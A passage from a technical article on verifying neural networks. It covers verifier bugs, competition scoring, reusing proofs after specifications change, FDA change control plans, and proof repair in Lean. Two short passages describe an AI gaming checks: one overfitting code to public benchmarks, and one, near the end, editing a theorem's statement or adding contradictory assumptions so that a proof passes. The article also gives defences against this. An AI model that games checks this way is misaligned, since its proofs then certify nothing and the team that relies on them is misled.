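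Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, did the opposite and built 225 queries on which the network is certain to be robust. One construction uses pairs of ReLUs that share an input s:

ReLU(s + b) - ReLU(s + c), with b > c

This difference is never negative. But if s lies between -1 and 1, b is 0.5 and c is 0, a verifier that bounds the two ReLUs separately can prove only that the difference is at least -1. Adding more pairs makes the query harder without changing the answer. With ten minutes per query, each of the five verifiers in the study confirmed between 105 and 193 of the 225 results. Some failures were timeouts, and others occurred because the tool did not support that type of network.

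Another construction computes the smallest change r to the input at which the network's label can change. The network is robust against changes of up to 0.999r, but not against changes slightly larger than r. At 0.999r, several verifiers reported violations that do not exist. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these false reports to numerical tolerances. A separate test just beyond r exposed a worse fault, in which a popular verifier mishandled conditions joined by "or" and reported false proofs. This bug affected robustness queries, one of the most common kinds, and the developers have since fixed it.

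Tolerances were also a problem in the competition's rules, because earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed a constraint by a small amount. Suppose the specification for the small network is y ≤ 2 and the tolerance is 0.0001. The input (1.0001, 0) lies just outside the square and gives an output of 2.0002, so it would have counted as a counterexample even though the property is true for every input in the square.

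Ladner and colleagues describe the stricter rule for 2026. The counterexample's input must now lie exactly within X, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output is in Y, the counterexample is valid and refutes any "proved" verdict from another tool. If the output misses Y by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still gets full points, but other tools receive no penalty, so two tools with contradictory verdicts can both score. This compromise is reasonable because the organisers' run also rounds and cannot settle such close cases.

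The organisers counted incorrect results in the regular track as follows.

| Tool | Queries solved | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |

The other five tools had none. The table does not show how many of these results were false proofs. Agate's developer, for example, reports that a last-minute bug in the code that prepares counterexamples made them invalid. Anyone choosing a verifier would benefit from separate counts of false proofs and invalid counterexamples, because a false proof can put an unsafe network into service, while an invalid counterexample wastes an engineer's time.

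### Does it matter who wrote the verifier?

A team at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The team calls it "vibe-coded", which usually means that people describe what they want and leave most of the code to the AI. Vibecheck solved 3,108 queries, 1,947 with proofs and 1,161 with counterexamples, and is one of the five tools with no incorrect results.

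Whether a person or an AI wrote a verifier is weak evidence of whether it is correct. Experts developed α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT over several years, and *SoundnessBench* still found bugs in all three. It is more reasonable to worry that nobody has read the AI-written code closely. An AI that keeps revising a program until it passes public benchmarks may also produce code that works on those benchmarks but fails elsewhere. Nothing suggests that this happened with vibecheck, but its competition results alone could not rule it out.

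The test record is better evidence, though more so for the counterexamples than for the proofs. The organisers replayed the counterexamples, so it doesn't matter how vibecheck found them. The evidence for the proofs is that no other tool found a valid counterexample. If the queries were a random sample and every false proof was detected, zero errors in 1,947 proofs would put the error rate below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. But some false proofs may have gone unnoticed. Vibecheck also adjusts its ReLU bounds in the same way as α,β-CROWN, so the two could share a mistake, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods. Test queries that developers have never seen would be more informative, and *SoundnessBench* points out that its counterexamples can be kept secret for this purpose.

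If a verifier produced certificates for a checker that had been proved correct, it wouldn't matter who wrote the verifier. A team could let an AI rewrite it every week, and a bug would lead to rejected certificates instead of false proofs. People would still have to review the specification and check that the query describes the deployed network. The competition's description of vibecheck lists many methods of analysis but no certificates, and most competing tools don't offer them either. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory certificates for "proved" verdicts as a longer-term goal.

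Until then, a team that needs to rely on a proof for a large network can run two verifiers that use different methods. It can also test both verifiers on similar networks for which the correct answer is known, including some with a counterexample just inside X. These tests can use the same "and" and "or" conditions as the real specification.

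## Working out which results survive a changed specification

When a team revises its specification, many of its old verification results may still hold. To find out which, the team compares the old and new versions of X, the set of inputs in the query, and Y, the set of undesired outputs. The comparison doesn't involve the network, so it takes little time even if the original proofs took hours.

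### Shrinking and growing queries

If a revision removes inputs from X or outputs from Y, the old proof already rules out every remaining way to violate the specification. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, call the new query a refinement of the old one when both concern the same network and the new X and Y lie inside the old ones. They prove that any combination of ReLU phases that is impossible under the old query is also impossible under its refinement. A proof of the whole property carries over as the special case in which no phase is fixed.

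Counterexamples, by contrast, remain valid if X or Y grows. If either set shrinks, an engineer has to check that the input is still in X and its output still in Y, which takes one run of the network. If the counterexample fails this check, we still don't know whether the property holds, because there may be other violations.

If X or Y grows, the old proof still covers part of the new query:

| | Output in the old Y | Output in the added part of Y |
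|---|---|---|
| Old input | The old proof rules this out | Still to check |
| New input | Still to check | Still to check |

So two queries remain. One checks the new inputs against all of the new Y, and the other checks the old inputs against only the added part of Y. Verifiers usually take X as a box, but the new inputs often form a frame around the old box. An engineer can cut this frame into at most two boxes per input dimension, or ten for the five dimensions of ACAS Xu.

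The word "stricter" causes mistakes here. A stricter requirement forbids more outputs, so its Y is larger. Elsaleh and colleagues describe a refined query as having stricter constraints. Fewer points satisfy that query, so the requirement behind it is weaker. The same confusion can arise with VNN-LIB files, where adding another `assert` line shrinks the query and weakens the requirement, while adding an alternative inside an `or` strengthens the requirement. If a change log entry reads only "tightened output constraints", an engineer can use a solver to check whether any output meets the new conditions but not the old ones. If none does, Y has not grown.

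### The rules applied to the small network

A proof that the network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 - x2) satisfies y ≤ 2.5 when both inputs are between -1 and 1 also proves the relaxed specification y ≤ 3. The change shrinks Y, the set of violating outputs, from those above 2.5 to those above 3, so the team doesn't need to rerun anything.

Tightening the specification to y ≤ 2.2 adds the outputs between 2.2 and 2.5 to Y. The verdict "proved" doesn't show whether the network can produce these outputs, but the bounds computed in the proof might. The branch-and-bound tree that proved y ≤ 2.5 had an upper bound of 2 in every leaf, so it also proves y ≤ 2.2. The Clip-and-Verify proof stopped at a bound of 2.4, so a team that used it would need to run the verifier again. The bounds are therefore worth saving along with the verdict. Without them, limiting the new query to outputs between 2.2 and 2.5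 saves little work, because the verifier still has to show that y never exceeds 2.2.

Extending the range of x1 to 1.5 adds a strip of inputs with x1 between 1 and 1.5. At (1.5, 0) both ReLUs output 1.5, so y is 3 and the specification y ≤ 2.5 fails. Everywhere in the strip, x1 is at least as large as both x2 and -x2, so both ReLUs are active and y equals 2·x1. The specification therefore holds up to x1 = 1.25 and fails beyond that.

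Suppose the team relaxes the limit to y ≤ 3 on the extended range. The point (1.5, 0) is no longer a counterexample, but the team still needs a proof. The old proof covers the original square, and in the added strip, 2·x1 is at most 3, so no case splits are necessary. A verifier that restarted on the whole rectangle would get a linear bound of about 3.89 and would have to split into cases.

### Several conditions and mixed revisions

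A specification made of several conditions holds when each condition holds, so a team should keep a separate result for each. Adding a condition then requires one new proof, and removing one requires none.

Dividing Y into parts can also save work within a single condition. Property 3 of ACAS Xu forbids "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. If engineers revise it to require a strong turn, Y contains the outputs in which "clear of conflict", "weak left" or "weak right" has the lowest score. The old proof covers "clear of conflict", so only the two weak turns remain to be checked.

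Many revisions are neither stricter nor weaker. For example, a new version for the small network might drop some old inputs, add new ones and lower the limit by covering x1 from -0.5 to 1.2 and requiring y ≤ 2.4. The old proof still applies where the two versions overlap, and the same two queries remain. In the new strip, 2·x1 is at most 2.4. For the old inputs, the saved bound of 2 rules out outputs between 2.4 and 2.5. If the new version instead set a lower limit on y, the old and new Y would not overlap and no part of the proof would carry over.

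A network proved to meet a condition also meets any weaker version of it, but other proofs may depend on the original condition. In the car-following proof described earlier, a network has to brake at 8 metres per second squared or more, which stops a car closing at 10 metres per second within 6.25 metres. If engineers relax the condition to 6.4 metres per second squared, the proof about the network still holds. But the car may now need 7.8 metres to stop, so the argument that it never hits the car in front fails. A team therefore has to record which arguments use which results.

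### Temporal properties and their assumptions

For a system that acts over time, the same rules apply to whole runs. X contains the runs that the assumptions about the environment allow, and Y contains the runs that break the guarantee. Dropping or weakening an assumption allows more runs, so X grows.

Take the specification G(pedestrian within 20 m ⇒ F≤5 braking), with the assumption that fog never exceeds 50%.

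| Revision | Effect | Old proof |
|---|---|---|
| Brake within 8 steps | Fewer runs break the guarantee | Carries over |
| Brake within 3 steps | More runs break the guarantee | Does not carry over |
| Pedestrian within 30 m | More situations require braking | Covers pedestrians within 20 m |
| Fog up to 70% | The assumption allows more runs | Covers runs with fog up to 50% |
| Fog up to 30% | The assumption allows fewer runs | Carries over |

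Changing "within 20 m" to "within 30 m" makes the whole formula stricter, because loosening a condition to the left of the arrow means the formula must hold in more cases. The formula still has to be proved for pedestrians between 20 and 30 metres away. After the last revision, the proof still holds but covers less.

A barrier certificate makes rechecking easier because each of its conditions concerns a different set of states. If the set of unsafe states grows, an engineer only has to check that the barrier function B is above 0 on the added states. If the set of initial states grows, the engineer only has to check that B is at most 0 on the added states. The condition on each step, which involves the network, needs rechecking only if the network or the environment model changes.

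Suppose a system halves x at every step, starts within ±1 and is unsafe from ±2 outwards, and the certificate B(x) = |x| - 1.5 proves it safe. If the unsafe region now begins at ±1.6, the certificate still works. If it begins at ±1.4, the certificate fails because B(1.4) is -0.1. The system is still safe, and the certificate |x| - 1.2 would prove it.

These rules don't apply to statistical guarantees. Suppose a controller fails in 1% of runs, and every failing run starts in a corner of the starting region where 10% of runs begin. If a revised specification keeps only that corner, the failure rate rises to 10%, even though the set of starting points has shrunk.

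### Covering new inputs or weights with an old proof

Engineers can often avoid a full proof for new inputs if they saved more than the final verdict from an earlier verification. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, by Chih-Hong Cheng and Rongjie Yan, shows how to do this for self-driving cars, where the input range grows whenever a car meets unfamiliar conditions and engineers keep fine-tuning the network.

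The method stores enclosures S1 to Sn, one for each layer, each containing every value its layer can produce. The first layer maps every input in X into S1, each later layer maps everything in the previous layer's enclosure into its own, and Sn contains no undesired outputs. Many verifiers compute such sets anyway.

One of their propositions is that the old proof covers the enlarged input set if every input in that set lands in S2 after two layers. This is sound because the old proof showed that the remaining layers send every point of S2 to an acceptable output, including points that no old input could reach. The old inputs land in S2 by construction, so only the new ones need checking, and only through the first two layers.

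Their example is a network that begins with

n1 = ReLU(x1 - 2·x2), n2 = ReLU(-2·x1 + x2), n3 = ReLU(x1 - x2)

n4 = ReLU(2·n1 + 2·n2 - n3)

With both inputs between -1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives n1 and n2 a maximum of 3 and n3 a minimum of 0, so the stored enclosure for n4 runs from 0 to 12. If both inputs can now reach 1.1, interval arithmetic gives n4 an upper limit of 12.4, which is outside the enclosure. But that value would require x2 to be -1 for n1 and 1.1 for n2 at the same time. An exact solver finds that n4 never exceeds 6.2, so the old proof still applies. The method works here because the old enclosure was loose, allowing values up to 12 when n4 never exceeded 6 on the original inputs.

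If the values leave S2, the engineer can compute new enclosures layer by layer until one fits inside the old enclosure for its layer. The engineer can also use a Lipschitz constant, a number ℓ such that the output never changes by more than ℓ times the change in the input. Suppose ℓ is 100, every new input lies within 0.02 of an old one, and the old outputs were between 1 and 8. The new outputs then lie between -1 and 10. If any output from -10 to 10 is acceptable, the property holds without further analysis of the network.

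For a fine-tuned network, the engineer checks whether each new layer still maps its old enclosure into the next layer's old enclosure. These checks are independent, so they can run in parallel. If one fails, the engineer can enlarge the enclosure that was too small and propagate it through the later layers until it fits inside an old enclosure. If it never fits, the engineer has to verify the whole network again. A failed check doesn't prove that the network violates the specification, because the point that landed outside the enclosure may be one that no real input produces.

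Cheng and Yan tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car that steers by camera. They verified only the layers after the image-processing part of its network, and set X to the range of values that entered those layers on recorded images, plus a margin. They then enlarged X to include values that fell outside this range during later driving.

| Time relative to the original proof | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
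|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger input range | 5.27% | 0.72% | 0.16% | 1.34% |
| Fine-tuned network | 37.52% | 4.19% | 4.68% | 8.52% |

The figures for fine-tuning include only the slowest of the parallel checks, so the total computing time was higher. Fine-tuning left the image-processing layers unchanged, which kept the inputs to the verified part comparable. Every property still held in all four cases, so these cases don't show how often the checks fail after larger changes.

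### A decision table

The table covers cases where the old proof was sound and the team saved any counterexamples it found. An old "unknown" result gives no information about the new query, although a smaller query may be easier to settle.

| Type of change | What survives | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Y shrinks (weaker requirement) | Proofs | Each counterexample, once; a new query if none still counts |
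| X shrinks (fewer inputs or stronger assumptions) | Proofs | The same, plus a check that something enforces the new limits |
| Y grows (stricter requirement) | Counterexamples | Saved bounds against the new Y, then old inputs against the added part |
| X grows (more inputs or weaker assumptions) | Counterexamples | New inputs against all of Y, using saved enclosures if possible |
| X or Y gains some parts and loses others | The proof for the common part | Both remaining queries and each counterexample |
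| A condition is added | Results for the other conditions | A query for the new condition |
| A condition is removed or relaxed | Proofs of the remaining conditions | Any wider argument that relied on the old condition |
| The network is retrained or fine-tuned | Nothing automatically | Each counterexample on the new network, then the layer checks or a full proof |
| The source of the samples behind a statistical guarantee changes | Nothing automatically | The statistical test, on new samples |

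When the table calls for a new proof, the verifier may still be able to reuse parts of its earlier search.

### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to decide when a changed medical device needs a new review. A December 2022 law lets it approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan specifies which changes the manufacturer may make and what tests each new version must pass. The manufacturer can then release versions that follow the plan without another submission.

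Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan contains a description of the planned modifications, a modification protocol with the methods and acceptance criteria, and an impact assessment comparing benefits with risks. A version that misses its performance criteria deviates from the plan. Releasing a significant change outside the plan will probably require a new submission.

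The acceptance criteria in a predetermined change control plan work like a specification that stays fixed while the model changes. Changing the criteria means revising the plan, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) expects most revisions to need fresh authorisation. Its *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (August 2026) also limits the plans to changes within the device's original intended use.

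Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis from scans, illustrates the kind of evidence such a plan can require. Version 2 added a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The plan allowed version 2 to be at most 10 percentage points worse than version 1 at detecting the disease and at recognising patients without it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the versions on the same 300 patients. Detection rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of -1.2 to +9.1 points. Correct recognition of patients without the disease rose from 86.6% to 88.0%, with an interval of -0.5 to +3.7 points. Both intervals lie well above -10, so version 2 met the plan's requirement.

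This is statistical evidence, so it doesn't carry over to smaller groups as a proof would. Among patients whose lung capacity was still good, both versions detected only 11.8% of cases. If each version were compared only with the one before and allowed to be 5 points worse, five updates could lose 25 points without failing a test. Comparing every version with the one the FDA originally authorised, as this study did, prevents that.

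The FDA's guidance on change control plans for AI-enabled devices is final, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed separate guidance on such plans for all medical devices among the documents to finalise. Broader guidance on managing AI-enabled devices over their lifetime was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

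*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI-enabled devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had such plans. In the European Union, the AI Act already exempts changes that a provider defined at the first assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. A proposed reform of the EU's medical device rules would introduce plans like those in the US. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that these plans help only with changes a manufacturer can foresee when it applies, which is often impossible for innovative AI devices.

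## Reusing earlier work when a proof must be redone

If comparing the old and new queries leaves something to prove, the verifier can reuse from an earlier search the list of cases, the bounds for each case, and the combinations of ReLU phases found to be impossible.

Let h1 and h2 be the outputs of the two ReLUs in the network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 - x2), with both inputs between -1 and 1. The proof of y ≤ 2.5 ended with three cases: h1 inactive, h1 active with h2 inactive, and both active. Suppose the team saved only this list and now needs to prove y ≤ 2.2. The verifier recomputes the bound on y in each case and gets 2 every time, which proves the new property. A new search would compute five bounds, because it would also try the whole input square and the case where h1 is active before splitting on h2. It would also have to choose which ReLUs to split.

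The same list works after retraining. If the first ReLU becomes ReLU(1.1·x1 + x2), the bounds in the three cases are 2, 2.1 and 2.1, so y ≤ 2.2 still holds. The linear bound for the whole square is 3.1, so a new search would have to split the square again.

Reusing the list cannot lead to a false proof, because the three cases cover every input and the verifier recomputes every bound. The cases cover every input because each ReLU is either active or inactive, whatever the weights are. A poor list can waste time, because the verifier must split a case further if its bound is too loose, as in any branch-and-bound search.

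### Search trees for an updated network

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) introduces IVAN, a tool based on this idea. IVAN is meant for networks whose weights have changed slightly, for example because engineers rounded them to save memory. The new network must have the same layout as the old one, since the saved tree refers to individual ReLUs.

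IVAN also improves the tree before reusing it. A split that barely tightens the bounds can double the number of cases below it, so IVAN deletes such splits and gives priority to those that helped most. In the worked example by Ugare and colleagues, a search from scratch computes nine bounds for the updated network. Starting from the five leaves of the old tree takes five, and starting from the improved tree takes three. Ugare and colleagues also prove that the old and new searches produce identical trees if the weights change by less than a certain amount. Larger changes, such as rounding the weights, usually produce similar trees.

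IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as a search from scratch on image classifiers, and up to 43 times as fast on single queries. On ACAS Xu, where it split input ranges instead of ReLU phases, it was on average 3.8 times as fast. The baselines were verification methods published between 2017 and 2021.

IVAN does not rank the saved cases by how likely they are to contain a counterexample. This wastes time when the new network violates the specification, because a verifier can stop at the first counterexample it finds. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces Olive, which ranks the cases by how close the saved bound was to a violation and how deep the case lies in the tree. Deeper cases have more phases fixed, so an apparent violation there is less likely to be a false alarm.

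If the team lowers the limit for the original small network to 1.8, the bound of 2 in each of the three saved cases is too high. Where both ReLUs are active, y is exactly 2·x1, so the verifier can get the counterexample (1, 0) directly from the formula. Where only h1 has a fixed phase, the bound of 2 might be an overestimate, so that case is a worse place to start.

Olive has a greedy version that always takes the most promising case and a balanced version that sometimes tries others, because the old tree may be a poor guide to the new network. *Network and specification*, a page on the project's website, gives an example of a small network that violates its specification. IVAN needs three attempts to find the counterexample, while Olive's greedy version finds it on the first.

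Zhang and colleagues tested Olive on 1,445 queries. They made 15 altered networks from five originals by deleting or rounding weights, and compared Olive with IVAN and ordinary branch and bound. Olive was clearly faster than IVAN on queries with counterexamples and about as fast on queries that ended in a proof. The experiments used input ranges for which the original search had produced a sizeable tree, so they don't show how the methods compare on easy queries. An engineer who has just tightened a specification may still prefer Olive, because the first version of a network often fails the new requirement.

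### Learned conflicts

A learned conflict is a stronger saved result than a list of cases, because it is a claim that no counterexample has a certain combination of phases. Suppose the specification for the small network is y ≤ 1.6. If both ReLUs are inactive, y is 0, so the verifier records the clause "h1 is active or h2 is active". It then finds the counterexample (1, 0), where y is 2.

The method of Elsaleh and colleagues reuses such clauses in later queries that refine the old one, where the clauses stay valid. If the team responds to the counterexample by limiting x1 to at most 0.5, X shrinks and the clause still holds.

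If Y grows, reusing an old conflict can make the verifier miss a real violation. Suppose the team adds the requirement that y be at least 0.1. The input (-0.5, 0) violates it, since both ReLUs are inactive there and y is 0. A verifier that kept the old conflict would skip this case and could report a false proof. Learned conflicts are therefore safe to reuse when a revision narrows the inputs or weakens the requirement, while a saved tree is safe to reuse after any change to X, Y or the weights.

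For larger networks, the verifier passes the clauses to a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a list of true-or-false conditions can all hold together. Suppose earlier queries produced three clauses:

- ReLU 1 or ReLU 2 is active.
- ReLU 2 or ReLU 3 is inactive.
- ReLU 1 or ReLU 3 is active.

If the search assumes that ReLU 1 is inactive, ReLU 2 must be active, so ReLU 3 must be inactive, which contradicts the last clause. The verifier can then drop the case without splitting it. Without the last clause, the verifier could still fix the phases of ReLUs 2 and 3, which tightens the bounds.

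Inheriting conflicts from an earlier query helps only if that query ended in a counterexample or a timeout, since a proof would also cover every refinement of the query. Elsaleh and colleagues added their method to the verifier Marabou and compared it with Marabou without reuse on three tasks. In all three, queries inherit conflicts from earlier queries that did not end in a proof.

One task was to find how far an image can change before a digit classifier changes its answer. The program tries a distance, and if it finds a counterexample, it tries a smaller distance, reusing the conflicts it has learned. This reuse cut the average time per image from 316 to 234 seconds. The search finished in time for 185 of the 1,000 images, up from 160.

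Another task used queries from training a certificate for the spacecraft-docking controller described earlier. If a query timed out after five seconds, the program cut its input box in half and reused the query's conflicts when solving each half. The average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds, a speedup of 1.92. These averages cover 491 queries and exclude 189 that never needed a cut. Since each of those took at most five seconds, including them would lower the speedup only to about 1.88.

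The remaining task was to find a small set of pixels that determines a classifier's answer for a traffic sign. Only 70 of the 1,000 images produced conflicts that later queries could reuse. For these, reuse reduced the average set from 849 to 844 pixels in the same time. Reuse did not help in roughly the first 20 seconds, when recording conflicts sometimes slowed the search slightly.

Shorter conflicts would probably help because they rule out more cases. For example, a recorded conflict may include ReLU 1 inactive, ReLU 2 active and ReLU 7 active, when the first two phases alone are impossible together. The resulting clause then has no effect when ReLU 7 is inactive. Finding the shortest conflict takes extra computation, and Elsaleh and colleagues left it to future work.

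### Templates for related specifications

Some requirements lead to hundreds of similar queries. For example, an engineer may want a digit classifier to give the right answer even if someone paints over any two-by-two patch of the image. A 28-by-28-pixel image has 729 such patches, and each needs its own query.

*Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2022) avoids some of the work with templates. A template is a set of values at a middle layer from which the verifier has proved that the rest of the network gives the right answer. For each patch, the verifier computes the possible values up to that layer and can stop there if they lie inside the template. Templates resemble the saved layer enclosures from the previous section, but the verifier creates templates on purpose and makes them as large as it can.

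A template can come from a different kind of specification. Fischer and colleagues let every pixel change by a small amount and search for the largest amount they can still verify. A patch can turn a black pixel white, so the patched images lie outside this set. But later layers mix information from the whole image, and the values for a patch often fall inside those for the small changes. When every pixel could change by 0.1, this happened for 61% of patches at the first layer and 83% at the fifth.

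The best layer for a template is a compromise, because a match at an earlier layer saves more work but fewer patches match there. In a seven-layer network, a match at the second layer can save at most five-sevenths of the work, which limits the speedup to a factor of 3.5. Fischer and colleagues measured a speedup of 1.83 at the second layer, compared with 1.08 at the first and 1.49 at the fourth.

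Templates at both the second and third layers cut the verification time for a digit image from 2.14 to 1.11 seconds. Using four templates per layer instead of one raised the share of patches matched from 94.1% to 95.0%, but the time rose to 3.49 seconds, longer than with no reuse. Across four fully connected networks, the speedup was 1.2 to 2 times for patches and 1.6 to 2.9 times for images that can rotate and change in brightness and contrast. Fischer and colleagues expect less benefit for networks where each value in the early layers depends on only a small region of the image, because a patch then affects only a few values, and these may differ from the ones that vary in the template.

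Templates could help a team that adds new kinds of disturbance to its specification. For example, if the specification already covers small changes to every pixel and the team adds painted-over patches, the verifier may be able to use the old proof to settle many of the new queries partway through the network.

### Inputs and weights that keep changing

A robot that predicts human movement may adapt its network to each person and meet a different range of speeds every minute. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, by Tianhao Wei and Changliu Liu, proposes verifying the network again after each change. To make this fast enough, the verifier reuses its earlier division of the inputs into boxes and does new work only where something has changed.

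In one example, a network takes one number between -5 and 3, and its output must stay between -2 and 12. The verifier splits the inputs at -1 and proves that the output lies between 2 and 10 on the left and between 0 and 5 on the right. If the input range is then extended down to -6, the result on the right still holds because those inputs haven't changed. On the left, the inputs extend by 1 and the network's Lipschitz constant is 2, so the output bounds widen by at most 2 in each direction, to 0 and 12. These are within the required range, so the verifier doesn't have to analyse the network again.

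The verifier can prove a property in advance for a range of weights. In the small network with ReLU(a·x1 + x2) as its first ReLU, the three saved cases give y ≤ 2.1 for every a between 0.9 and 1.1. Retraining can then move a anywhere in this range without a new proof. A wider range allows more retraining but gives looser bounds.

Wei and Liu tested these methods on a motion-prediction network with 100 neurons in each hidden layer.

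| What changed | Time without reuse | Time with reuse | Inputs verified, without → with reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input range | 11.2 s | 0.95 s | 99.9% → 97.0% |
| All weights | 11.6 s | 0.43 s | 93.7% → 93.1% |
| Weights of the last layer | 11.4 s | 0.12 s | 94.4% → 93.7% |

The reported speedup of up to 100 times comes from the last row, where the speedup is about 94. In that case, the verifier left about 6% of the input set unverified with or without reuse, so these runs don't prove the property for every input. The weights changed by only about 0.0005 at each step, and larger changes gave smaller speedups. For an image classifier, the methods made verification about 1.7 times as fast when the image gradually dimmed and 9.6 times as fast when the weights changed.

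### Why the speedups are not comparable

| Method | What changes | Baseline | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned conflicts | Inputs shrink | Marabou without reuse | 1.35 and 1.92, from average times |
| IVAN | Weights | Older methods, from scratch | 2.4 and 3.8, geometric means |
| Shared certificates | Patches, rotation and brightness | DeepZ, which doesn't split cases | 1.2 to 2.9 |
| Online verification | Input range or weights | Set-based reachability with splitting | 1.7 to about 94 |

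Online verification's largest speedup in this table is for a change to a single layer, which leaves most of the network's computation untouched, while the figures for IVAN come from changes that can affect every layer. The table therefore doesn't establish that online verification is the best method.

The averages also measure different things. A geometric mean multiplies the speedups of n queries and takes the nth root. Suppose one query falls from 16 seconds to 1 and another takes 1,000 seconds both times. The speedups are 16 and 1, so their geometric mean is 4, but the total time falls by only 1.5%, and the ratio of average times is about 1.015. The geometric mean reasonably describes a typical query, but a team with a deadline cares about the total time.

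A speedup also depends on how slow the baseline is. If a modern verifier settles a query ten times as fast as an older one, doubling the older one's speed is of little use. These experiments don't show how much α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, would gain from the same techniques. A team can find out whether reuse saves time on its own queries by comparing the total time with reuse, including the time to save and load old results, with the time the best available verifier takes from scratch.

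### When a theorem changes in a proof assistant

A proof script is a list of instructions that a proof assistant follows to derive a theorem from the assumptions. Each instruction depends on the exact form of the statements before it, so a small revision can break the script even when the theorem is still true.

Suppose a specification requires a car's stopping distance d to be less than the gap g to the car in front, and g to be less than the range r of its sensor. It follows that d is less than r. A revision then allows d to equal g. In Lean, the old and new versions are:

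```
theorem in_range_v1 {d g r : ℝ} (h1 : d < g) (h2 : g < r) : d < r :=
  lt_trans h1 h2

theorem in_range_v2 {d g r : ℝ} (h1 : d ≤ g) (h2 : g < r) : d < r :=
  lt_of_le_of_lt h1 h2
```

The old proof uses `lt_trans`, the fact that a < b and b < c imply a < c. Applying it here requires d < g, but the revised assumption provides only d ≤ g, so Lean would reject the old proof for the new theorem. The repaired proof uses a fact that combines one weak and one strict inequality.

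Proof repair usually starts by running the old script on the new statement. The proof assistant reports which steps no longer work and what is left to prove. An engineer should then check whether the new theorem is true, because a false one can't be proved. If it is, the engineer replaces a broken step, reruns the script and moves on to the next failure. Sometimes an intermediate theorem also needs a new statement, which can break every proof that uses it.

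Programs can automate parts of this work. Some search known facts and earlier repairs for replacement steps. Others translate a proof systematically when the old and new definitions express the same information in different forms, such as a speed in metres per second instead of kilometres per hour.

Teams can also write proofs that break less often. A step that calls `linarith`, Lean's automatic procedure for linear inequalities, would have worked for both versions above. Proving theorems for variables instead of fixed numbers also helps. The car-following proof described earlier holds for any braking rate, so it needs no repair when the team changes that rate.

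### Proofs written by AI

For a long time, most teams did not use proof assistants because writing and maintaining proofs took too much work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the verification of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

Language models have greatly reduced the work of writing proofs. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) argues that they suit this work unusually well because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) describes how the company's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

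A month later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) applied the same ability to software. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software on large numbers of generated inputs. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs total 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library.

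EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for every input under 64 megabytes. The proofs assume a model of the RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

These proofs are about ordinary code, not neural networks. They are relevant to a learned system because ordinary code surrounds the network, decoding camera images, converting units and checking an agent's tool calls. A proof that an image decoder never crashes doesn't show that the network will recognise a pedestrian, or even that the decoder produces the right image, because a decoder that swaps left and right can run without crashing.

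A team that revises its specifications often has less need to repair old proofs when new ones take little effort to produce. An AI can write a new proof from scratch without anyone having to understand the old script. People are unlikely to read 1.5 million lines of proof, so they should spend their time on the theorem's statement and assumptions.

An AI that has to make a broken proof pass may change the theorem's statement instead of the proof. In the car example, it could restore the assumption d < g, which the team had dropped, and Lean would accept the old proof. It could also add two assumptions that contradict each other, such as v > 10 and v < 5, from which any conclusion follows. Both proofs would be valid, but neither would establish what the team wanted. A team can guard against this by keeping the approved statements in a file that the AI cannot edit. It should also use Lean's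 `#print axioms` command to list the axioms (unproved principles) each theorem depends on, since adding an axiom can have the same effect as adding an assumption.

### When to start afresh

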